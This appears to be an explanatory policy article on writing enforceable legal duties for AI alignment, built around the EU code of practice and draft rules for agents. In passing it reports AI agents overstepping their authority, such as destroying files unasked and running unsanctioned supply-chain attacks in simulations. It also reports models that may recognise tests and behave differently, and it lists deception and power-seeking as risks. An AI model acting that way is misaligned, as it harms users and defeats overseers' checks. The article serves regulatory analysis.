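# Technical rules for AI alignment: turning research into enforceable requirements

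## What makes an alignment requirement enforceable

An alignment requirement is a legal duty about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its developers and users intend. Governments have begun to write such duties for the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the company that trains and releases the model. A requirement is enforceable when someone other than the developer can check compliance and a breach has a consequence. Many rules for food, cars and chemical plants meet both conditions. Alignment is harder to write rules for, partly because researchers still disagree about what the word covers.

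### Alignment, capability, propensity and safeguards

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a common definition of alignment, which is making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice research deals only with behaviour and uses the narrower definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." A regulator can use this definition provided that it also covers unobserved behaviour, because otherwise a model that behaved well only in front of an inspector would count as aligned. Alignment is then the degree to which a model's behaviour follows what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

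Capability is what a model can do when someone deliberately elicits its best performance. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise, and alignment mostly concerns propensity. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk a model poses, such as refusal training, filtering, monitoring or restricted access. Safeguards and propensities overlap somewhat, since refusal training works by changing a propensity.

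GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, fits all three descriptions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates its cybersecurity capability as Critical, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. To measure propensity, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards include training against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI distinguishes two dangers that such safeguards must cover: malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Alignment duties mainly concern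 the second.

A law could regulate an AI system's capabilities, its tendencies or how it is monitored without addressing the others. A duty that applied above a certain capability level would cover Astra however well it behaved, and a duty to monitor Astra would not change its tendencies.

A model's propensity to misbehave can also vary by task, so a single number can't capture it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models did. This need not contradict OpenAI's result, because the tasks differed. A model may overstep less in routine coding and more in a simulated attack. If a rule required each new model to misbehave less than the one before it, Astra's compliance might depend on whether the rule specified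 OpenAI's tasks or AISI's.

### The five parts of an enforceable duty

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese divided regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. AI rules need a fifth component, evidence, which he does not list separately, because a regulator cannot enforce a command that nobody knows how to verify. A tailpipe emissions limit can specify all five components, unlike the sentence "models shall be aligned with human values".

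| Part | Car emissions limit | "Models shall be aligned with human values" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The manufacturer | Nobody; the grammatical subject is the model |
| What must they do, or what must be true? | Emissions stay below a stated level | An undefined relation to undefined values |
| What evidence shows it? | A laboratory test under set conditions | None |
| Who checks? | The environmental agency | Nobody |
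| What follows from a breach? | Legal action and payment | Nothing |

The emissions rule has all five parts, but it has still failed badly. In the 1990s, makers of heavy diesel truck engines in the United States had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions under more than a dozen conditions of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that their onboard computers adjusted the fuel mix on the road for responsiveness instead of clean exhaust. The EPA sued in 1998, and the makers contested the claim but agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash write in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that the EPA had never collected a larger enforcement settlement.

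Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected when they were connected to laboratory monitoring equipment, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as many pollutants as the legal limits had led everyone to assume, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The law already forbade such "defeat devices", but the evidence for enforcing the ban was weak. Regulators took years to find the problem, and did so only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. AI developers face a very similar problem with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to design to detect tests, a model may learn to recognize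 them without anyone at the company intending it.

Evidence can also mislead when no one cheats. The first American airbag standards called for crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers met the standards, but the airbags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. An alignment test made up only of coding tasks could similarly miss failures that occur in other tasks.

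Suppose a law requires every developer of a frontier model to ensure that its models are aligned with human values, to file test results with a safety agency, and to pay a fine if the agency finds a breach. The law specifies who must comply, what they must file and what the penalty is, but the agency could not apply it because it doesn't define "aligned." *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) reports that people who use the word differ over which properties a system must have, and often also over what counts as the system. On one conception in that paper, an AI is aligned if it reliably does what people want it to do. A model that competently helped a fraudster would then be aligned with its user, which is presumably not what the law's drafter intended.

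Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* offers a good test for such cases, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. If not, the provider's internal documents tend to define what the law means, because courts have nothing else to consult. The article's example of the harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction.

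A vaguely worded statute can still be enforceable if more detailed guidance defines its terms. American employment law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between protected groups, but the statute does not define a disparity. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 set out how to measure pass rates by group, how large a gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. An alignment duty would need similar guidelines. They might, for example, bar the release of a model that took actions outside its authorized scope in more than a stated share of runs, on tasks that the agency had chosen and the developer had not seen. An agency could check compliance with that rule, but the rule would cover only a small part of what people mean by alignment, so the drafter has to decide how much breadth to give up for a test that works.

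### Three designs of rule

The hypothetical release bar is one of several ways to frame a command. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, applies when the firm acts and specifies the measure it must take. A performance-based rule applies to the output and specifies the result. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to analyse its own risks and write procedures to control them, and usually to document and review how those procedures work.

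Prescriptive rules suit industries where firms are similar and the technology changes little. A rule such as "install a particular type of valve" is easy to follow and easy to check. But the regulator must know in advance that the valve will work in every plant and will still be the best choice years later. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that any regulator knows this much about AI. They point out that banning racial variables from a model's data would not stop discrimination if the model learned to discriminate from zip codes. They accept prescriptive rules in narrow cases where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

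A regulator needs less engineering knowledge to enforce a performance rule but better measurement tools, since it has to measure the result, or something that tracks it closely, without having to know how to achieve it. For carbon dioxide, a regulator can calculate emissions from the inputs to a process instead of measuring them at the chimney. So far, there is no proxy of that quality for an AI model's propensities. Coglianese and Crum think that an AI-assisted car brake could reasonably face the same test as any other brake, but that general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform test to cover.

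Management-based rules suit cases where the regulator can neither measure the result well nor specify what firms should do to achieve it. Meat inspection became such a case when microbes became the main concern, because inspectors could not detect them by looking at and smelling carcasses. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a firm maps its process, identifies the hazards at each stage and finds the points where it can control them. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check, and plans what to do if a check fails. It keeps records throughout. Government inspectors need not approve the plan beforehand, but they may read it, examine the records and take their own samples. They can find a violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the plant.

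Here the regulator needs a sense of what competent risk control looks like and enough expertise to recognise a hollow plan. The expertise is harder to come by. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may produce the required analyses by just "going through the motions" unless someone audits them. A rule can also require too little. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to draw up reduction plans and have a state-authorized planner certify them, but did not require firms to carry them out. There is some evidence that the approach works. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after HACCP. But *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a presentation of a US National Academies study, reported little systematic evidence on the advantages of any of the designs.

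Coglianese and Crum conclude that AI calls mainly for management-based rules. They argue this partly from the variety of AI, which ranges from skin-cancer detectors to film recommendations, but that variety matters less for frontier models, which only a few companies build. The better reasons are that methods change quickly and that alignment is hard to measure. If so, the conclusion is provisional, because a reliable measure of one propensity would make a performance rule for it sensible, even if others remained hard to measure.

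The fourth design in the National Academies framework is the general duty, which names the ultimate outcome and leaves everything else to the firm. One of its examples is "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards", and "models shall be aligned with human values" would be another general duty. The workplace duty has the advantage of the word "recognized", which points an inspector to knowledge outside the employer's own opinion. General duties can back up more specific rules, but their consequences come only after something has gone wrong, and they give little direction to a firm that does not know what to do. In the pipeline and offshore oil industries that the study examined, regulators used all of these designs together.

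### The instruments that carry a rule

Any of these designs can appear in several kinds of legal text, which differ in who writes them and how firmly they bind.

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can create duties and penalties but is slow to amend. Legislatures therefore often leave the detail to delegated regulations, which are binding rules that an agency writes under powers from the statute. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, to issue rules on chemical accidents. OSHA's 1992 regulation set the specific requirements, including a hazard analysis for each process, yearly certification of operating procedures and a compliance audit every three years. A statute can also delegate too much. Critics said they could not evaluate Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in 2025, because it left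 so much to future regulations, according to Just Security.

A technical standard is a document from a standards body that details how a firm can meet a general legal duty. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain that following a standard is optional in the EU, but firms that do so get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume they comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of a specification for medical tests, such as those for HIV, which the European Commission wrote itself. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds the test must exceed. No specification for AI is this exact, and the standards bodies missed their August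 2025 deadline for standards on the AI Act's high-risk systems.

A code of practice is looser. Under the EU AI Act, developers may choose to follow one to show that they comply with binding duties. A voluntary commitment is not tied to any such duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company document that defines the Critical level, began as a voluntary commitment, and it answers some of the five questions fairly well. It identifies the company it applies to and describes a capability in terms that an expert could test. But OpenAI wrote the commitment and judges whether it has kept it. A statute could require developers to follow their own published frameworks and penalize breaches, though the developers would still have chosen the standards.

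## Why research findings do not convert directly into legal text

If lawmakers don't want developers to choose their own standards, they have to write some themselves, and for alignment they must draw on research. A study may show that a model sometimes deceives its users or does things nobody asked for. To turn that finding into a rule, a drafter has to define the behaviour, find a measure for it, show that the measure is valid, set a limit, and let an outsider check the result. Research already helps with the definition and the measure, although a court could not use most of the definitions as they stand. It offers much less on validity, limits and outside checks.

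### From a finding to a rule

A legal definition has to work for strangers who disagree, while researchers only need theirs to hold within one experiment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, found 32 papers that define alignment as a set of safety constraints, roughly meaning that a model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it. In those papers, "safety" also covers bias and contested ethical questions. A statute that used the word in this sense would be open to all of those disputes.

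These papers typically measure safety with sets of harmful prompts, lists of what the model should refuse, and scoring rubrics. Such tests are easy to run, but the survey found that researchers often take the underlying standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards are valid, or whether criteria written for one population suit another. For a regulator, a test is valid if its results predict how the model behaves in use. A model could refuse every prompt in a set and still cause damage as an agent with access to someone's email.

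Researchers can usually stop at showing that one model misbehaves less than another, but lawmakers have to set a limit on how much misbehavior is allowed. Aircraft designers work to a limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that nobody can compute an equivalent for alignment, because there are no base rates for catastrophic AI failures, there is no full list of the ways models fail, and the systems keep changing.

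Testing alone can't justify a very low limit on a model's error rate. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 error-free runs to support a limit of one in a thousand, and three billion to support a limit of one in a billion. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test. Aircraft designers don't measure their failure rates this way either. They set a target rate and use engineering analysis to argue that the design meets it, but they know much more about how their systems fail than AI developers do.

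An outside checker needs the same version of the model, the same tasks and a complete record of what the model did. Developers have all of this but may be reluctant to share it because of security or commercial confidentiality.

### Two phrases from the EU code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. An outsider could check one phrase in it, but nobody could check another.

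Developers who sign the code must list the attackers their security is meant to withstand, and the list must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations by non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

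An auditor could apply this definition by hiring ten people with the right background, giving them the specified money and time, and seeing whether they managed to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. People could still argue about who counts as experienced, and one failed attack would not prove that every such team would fail. But a successful attack would show that the developer's defences fell short, even if the developer had thought them adequate.

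An appendix to the code lists "misalignment with human intent" first among the model propensities that may be sources of risk. The code gives no measure for it and doesn't specify whether the intent is the developer's, the user's or the public's, or how far a model must depart from it to count as misaligned. An auditor testing for it would have to settle those questions herself, and the developer could reasonably reject her answers.

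A security requirement that specifies an attacker's resources is easier to check than a ban on misalignment, mainly because people already know how to count staff, months and euros. It doesn't require anyone to measure how secure the company is in general. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model does and what someone meant, and people seldom write down everything they mean. A drafter could still write an alignment rule that specifies the testers' resources. For example, it might require that ten experienced testers with two months and full access fail to get an agent to delete files outside its assigned folder. That would be checkable, but it would cover only one kind of misalignment.

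The list of propensities only sets out what developers should consider when they look for risks, and it can do that without a way to measure them. The lack of a measure matters more when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code calls for measurable risk tiers but defines them by capabilities and makes propensities optional, so a developer can set its tiers without any measure of alignment.

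### Three draft rules for agents that exceed their authority

A more concrete finding gives the drafter a better chance. AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a command line, sometimes go beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on harmless tasks, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding products. In one example, three of the four products destroyed an old configuration file without the user's approval. A legislator who wanted to act on this could start with a ban:

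*A developer shall not release a model that tends to act outside the scope its user has authorised.*

A legal rule against overreach by AI agents fails because overreach is hard to define. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer its scope from context, and so would a court. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went too far. For example, the agent phoned the airport without being asked and read the user's bank activity to help budget a trip. The researchers could label these actions as overreach because they had written the script. In a real dispute, the developer would say that budgeting a trip implies looking at the bank account, and some users would agree.

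Inspectors would probably disagree too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation, even though they had a health code to consult. The word "tends" makes disagreement more likely, because the ban might cover every agent on the market if read strictly and none if read loosely.

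The drafter could replace the ban with a number, as in the release bar suggested earlier:

*In the named test, a model shall act outside its authorised scope in no more than 1% of runs.*

The test's designers now decide what counts as out of scope, which settles the argument about definitions but leaves a problem with the test's validity. The obvious way to make the labels certain is to write the authorised scope into the prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports that this changes what the test measures, because the agent can match its actions against the text instead of inferring the boundary. Most users don't write out the scope, so the more certain the labels become, the less the test resembles the situation the rule is about. Keeping the test tasks secret would stop developers from training on the answers, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

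The number also depends on how attempts are counted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It measures how often a model oversteps its authorization in a single run, and how often it does so at least once in three attempts at the same task. If a model oversteps in 1% of runs, independently each time, it will overstep at least once in three attempts on about 3% of tasks. The same model could therefore pass or fail the same legal limit, depending on which figure the rule used.

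The benchmark also measures a safe-completion rate, which was 75.7% for single runs on one subset of tasks. This rate matters for the draft because an agent could satisfy a limit on scope violations by doing nothing.

No study cited here provides a reason for setting the limit at 1%, or at any other figure. A single rate also counts an unnecessary phone call the same as a deleted database. The sample may be too small as well. Each setting in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* covers 286 tasks, and by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect score would not quite exclude a true rate of 1%.

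A drafter who gave up on the number might turn to a management-based rule:

*Before release, a developer shall test whether its model acts outside its authorised scope, report the results to the agency, and justify its decision to release.*

This avoids the need for a universal definition or limit, but an outsider can check very little. The developer chooses the tasks, the meaning of "scope" and the standard for a good justification. It could comply by running fifty easy tasks and reporting an excellent score. It could also miss violations unintentionally. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires complete logs of every channel through which an agent could take a forbidden action, because the verdict leaves out any action that the observer misses. The draft does not require logs. An agency could confirm that it had received the report, but it would have to judge the justification by the developer's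 own criteria.

The reporting duty is still the best of the three to build on, because an agency can fix its flaws one at a time. The agency could require at least one public benchmark alongside the developer's own tests, ask for full logs, and rerun a sample of the tasks itself. The ban can't work until someone defines scope, and the numerical limit needs evidence of validity that doesn't exist yet.

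### The evidence in alignment papers

If a developer challenged any of these rules in court, the agency would have to defend the studies behind it. Navaie checked whether ten alignment papers met basic standards of evidence. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to refute its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, all of them papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or robustness, where such tests are the purpose of the research. The other six, on training from human feedback and on the inner workings of models, reported none.

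Navaie's study is a pilot, and he did all the coding himself. It covered only ten papers, so the true share with independent verification could be as high as 27.8%, and for now the figures are weak evidence about the whole field. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. But a regulator only needs to know whether anyone has repeated the particular study she wants to rely on, and Navaie's result suggests that she shouldn't assume so. A frank limitations section helps other researchers, but it doesn't replace confirmation by a second team.

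Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, one of which would require at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. The code would not certify that a system is safe, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose model. He compares the code to clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable. But a laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which a legal requirement might solve.

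### Competing explanations for the gap

A June 2026 Just Security article attributes the gap mainly to the lack of a shared vocabulary between AI safety researchers and specialists in AI regulation. The safety researchers, who mostly come from computer science and engineering, ask how systems fail and how to test them. The regulation specialists, who mostly come from law, ask who is responsible and what rights people have to challenge a decision. The article sees signs of this divide in the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and also to allow human oversight. If people can't effectively oversee the most accurate system, the Act leaves the conflict to unfinished technical standards. Even *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a research agenda that calls for the disciplines to work together, addresses its evaluations to technical researchers and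 its institutional proposals mainly to governance and legal researchers.

Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, instead of one group reviewing the other's text. That would probably have improved the ban on exceeding authorised scope, since an engineer would have asked how a test could detect the boundary. It would have helped less with the numerical limit, because even a lawyer and an engineer who understood each other perfectly wouldn't know whether the test predicted real behaviour.

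One reason research findings do not convert directly into legal text is that the necessary technical tools are missing. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical state of the art and found that many rules depended on methods that did not exist. For example, the EU AI Act required developers to evaluate models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but a 2023 review found no evaluations for many kinds of risk.

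Some of this is out of date, because there are now at least two benchmarks for agents that exceed their authority. As recently as May 2026, *Overeager Coding Agents* could still say that nobody had measured such behaviour on harmless tasks before. Outside checking has improved more slowly than measurement. Regulators often need to verify a claim about a system without direct access to it, and Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still describe this as an open problem.

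Guha and colleagues separate technical feasibility, which is whether an agreed method exists, from institutional feasibility, which is whether a government has the capacity to use it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that missing methods are not the only obstacle. The law required bias audits, and methods for comparing hiring rates between groups were decades old. Yet the city twice delayed enforcement, originally due to begin in January 2023, because so many people sent comments and asked what the audits had to contain. The final rule named the metrics, but disagreements over its details continued.

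A regulator's capacity depends heavily on its staff. Reuel and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, although their figures come from a 2017 survey. They also point to the Boeing 737 crashes, where regulators' engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software and wrongly classed it as low-risk. When the EU published its code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited the UK's AISI as a model for recruitment, though AISI has no regulation to enforce.

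Just Security observes that industry members of standards groups also have an incentive to keep specifications loose. Reuel and colleagues note that standards bodies depend heavily on the industries they write for. That dependence does little harm when everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that work together, but it is riskier when the standard determines a developer's legal duties. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping one engineer in standards meetings costs more than $300,000 a year, which large companies can afford more easily than universities or charities.

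The incentive is plausible, but Just Security gives no example of a standard that companies weakened. It also acknowledges that a company that writes its own standard can't be sure a court will accept it. Some companies might therefore prefer a clear rule.

The late European standards are consistent with all of these explanations, so we can't tell from them which is right. Because of the delay, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These standards concern uses such as hiring, education and border control. The alignment of frontier models is a separate and probably harder subject.

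Standards can also take a long time to develop even when nobody obstructs them. Guha and colleagues recount that American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986. The United States did not collect ten fingerprints at all its visa offices and airports until 2008. Fingerprints did not change in that time, but an AI standard that took even five years might describe models that nobody used any more.

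For alignment, the lack of tools is probably the most basic of these obstacles. More staff, better drafting and public-spirited companies would all help, but the rule would still need a valid measure.

### From legal text to tests

Some researchers have started with the law instead. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the requirements of the EU AI Act into technical requirements for language models, then looked for existing benchmarks that matched them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the resulting suite and reports that none of the 12 models COMPL-AI's developers tested with it fully complied with the Act.

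COMPL-AI rightly concludes that its scores can't become findings about compliance until concrete standards exist. A benchmark score of 0.8 doesn't show whether a model complies with the law unless someone has specified the score the law requires. COMPL-AI also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks. Its suite appears to list no technical requirement for human agency, one of the Act's underlying principles and among those closest to alignment.

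Marino and Lane argue that AI systems change too quickly for people to check their compliance by hand, and they propose software with two parts. An "Inspector" would continually assess whether a system complied with the law, and a "Mechanic" would repair any faults. They reject a single overall score like COMPL-AI's because the Mechanic needs information on which provision the system breached and which component was responsible. A regulator who orders a developer to fix a model needs the same information. Marino and Lane concede that a regulator who ran the Inspector from outside the company might not have enough access to get it. The software would also need a definition of compliance, and somebody would still have to write one for a propensity such as exceeding authorised scope.

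## How current laws and codes word the duty

The main legal texts on frontier models do not define compliance for such a propensity either. Most are management-based rules, which require developers to assess their own risks, document how they control them and report serious failures. The EU's code of practice is the most detailed, and the California and New York statutes are much shorter. The US federal government reviews new models under secret criteria. Developers' own frameworks can be quite precise, but the developers can rewrite them.

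### The EU code, from framework to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes with the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what developers must do about these risks. The Safety and Security Chapter of the code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds detail in ten commitments.

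A developer that signs the code first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will manage risk. The framework must include the developer's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards needed at each risk level, and an estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Within five business days of finalizing it, the developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. At least once a year, the developer must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it.

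The developer then lists the particular model's risks, drawing on five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. Four risks go on the list for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. A signatory therefore has to include alignment in its assessment, even if it considers the subject irrelevant to its product.

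To work out where a risk might come from, the developer consults a list of ten propensities. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, harmful use of capabilities, hallucination, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Some of these aren't really propensities. For example, a model that performs unreliably may just lack the capability.

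Lawlessness is probably the most usable entry. It means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. If an agent read a stranger's email, an inspector could ask what the law would have required of a human assistant, a question lawyers have plenty of experience with. She would have no comparable standard for judging "misalignment with human intent."

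Next, the developer analyses the risks by gathering background information, evaluating the model, working out how each harm might come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The developer continues to monitor the model after release. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, and that the results feed into the risk assessment. This analysis could reveal propensities that a test did not, particularly in a model that can detect when it is being tested.

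### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The code's central rule is that a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the signatory must withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and again identifies the risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable.

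The developer sets the criteria for "acceptable" under this rule, and the code requires it to describe and justify them. A cautious developer and a more daring one could therefore assess identical models, reach opposite decisions and both comply, if each had a decent justification. This makes the rule different from a performance rule, even though it appears to ban models that are too dangerous.

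According to CSET, requiring developers to define their risk levels in advance offers some protection, because they can't then adjust their tolerance when a release date approaches. The constraint is useful but weaker than CSET suggests, because the code also lets developers update their frameworks. A developer could still raise a limit before a release, but it would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office.

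The criteria also fit alignment badly, because the risk tiers must cover capabilities but need not cover propensities. A developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four mandatory risks, which include loss of control. If a model stays below every capability tier but often ignores instructions to stop, the code requires the developer to take that finding into account and includes a safety margin for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how much the finding should count.

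An exemption has a similar weakness. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. For propensities, the developer must only know of no differences that could foreseeably increase the risk and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. A developer that hadn't tested the new model's propensities might honestly know of no such differences.

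If the developer needs safeguards to make a risk acceptable, the code is more specific about security than about safety. It lists security measures, such as encrypting the model's weights, and a developer that omits one must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. For safety, it requires measures that are "appropriate" and sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them. It gives optional examples, such as filtering out training data that might produce undesirable propensities and defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards. An auditor could quickly check for encryption but would have to argue with the developer about whether its safety training was appropriate.

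Finally, the developer writes a Model Report and normally gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The statement of conditions may be the most useful part for enforcement. If a developer wrote that its justification depended on monitoring that catches unauthorised actions, and the monitoring then missed several, the AI Office could hold the developer to that statement. Developers publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, which CSET regrets.

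### What happens to a signatory that gets it wrong

The code does fairly well on the five-part test. It binds an identifiable company, requires a definite series of steps, and produces written evidence for a named regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*).

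Sources disagree about how much legal protection the code gives a developer. According to CSET, signatories get a presumption of conformity, just as firms that follow a technical standard do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rejects this. Article 55(2) of the Act lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but the presumption in Article 40(1) applies only to harmonised standards, meaning those the EU has published in its Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The later paper's reading is more convincing because it is based on the wording of the articles. If it is right, a signatory can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree.

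The code also binds only those who sign it, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, removed that power. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The developer and the regulator then have to work from the Act's vague wording.

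Martino Lena's main objection applies to signatories too. She argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring developers to choose a particular way. This would make frameworks easier to compare and unusually lax choices easier to spot, but it would not give the AI Office a limit to enforce.

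### How a vague duty becomes a checklist

A regulator can also make a vague duty more exact by interpreting it. Commitment 8 of the code covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to define four responsibilities clearly: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The developer then allocates them "as suitable" for its structure. On its own, that phrase would let almost any company claim its existing arrangements were suitable.

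The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret a statute, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to derive implementation priorities for all three measures in the commitment and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

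This measure lends itself to a checklist because the code presumes that a developer has complied if certain arrangements are in place. For example, a committee of the supervisory board might oversee systemic risk, while a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. An inspector can check these arrangements with yes-or-no questions, using an organisation chart and meeting minutes. Measure 8.3, which requires a "healthy risk culture", would be harder to check this way. The code suggests an anonymous staff survey as one indicator, but people could reasonably disagree about what result is healthy.

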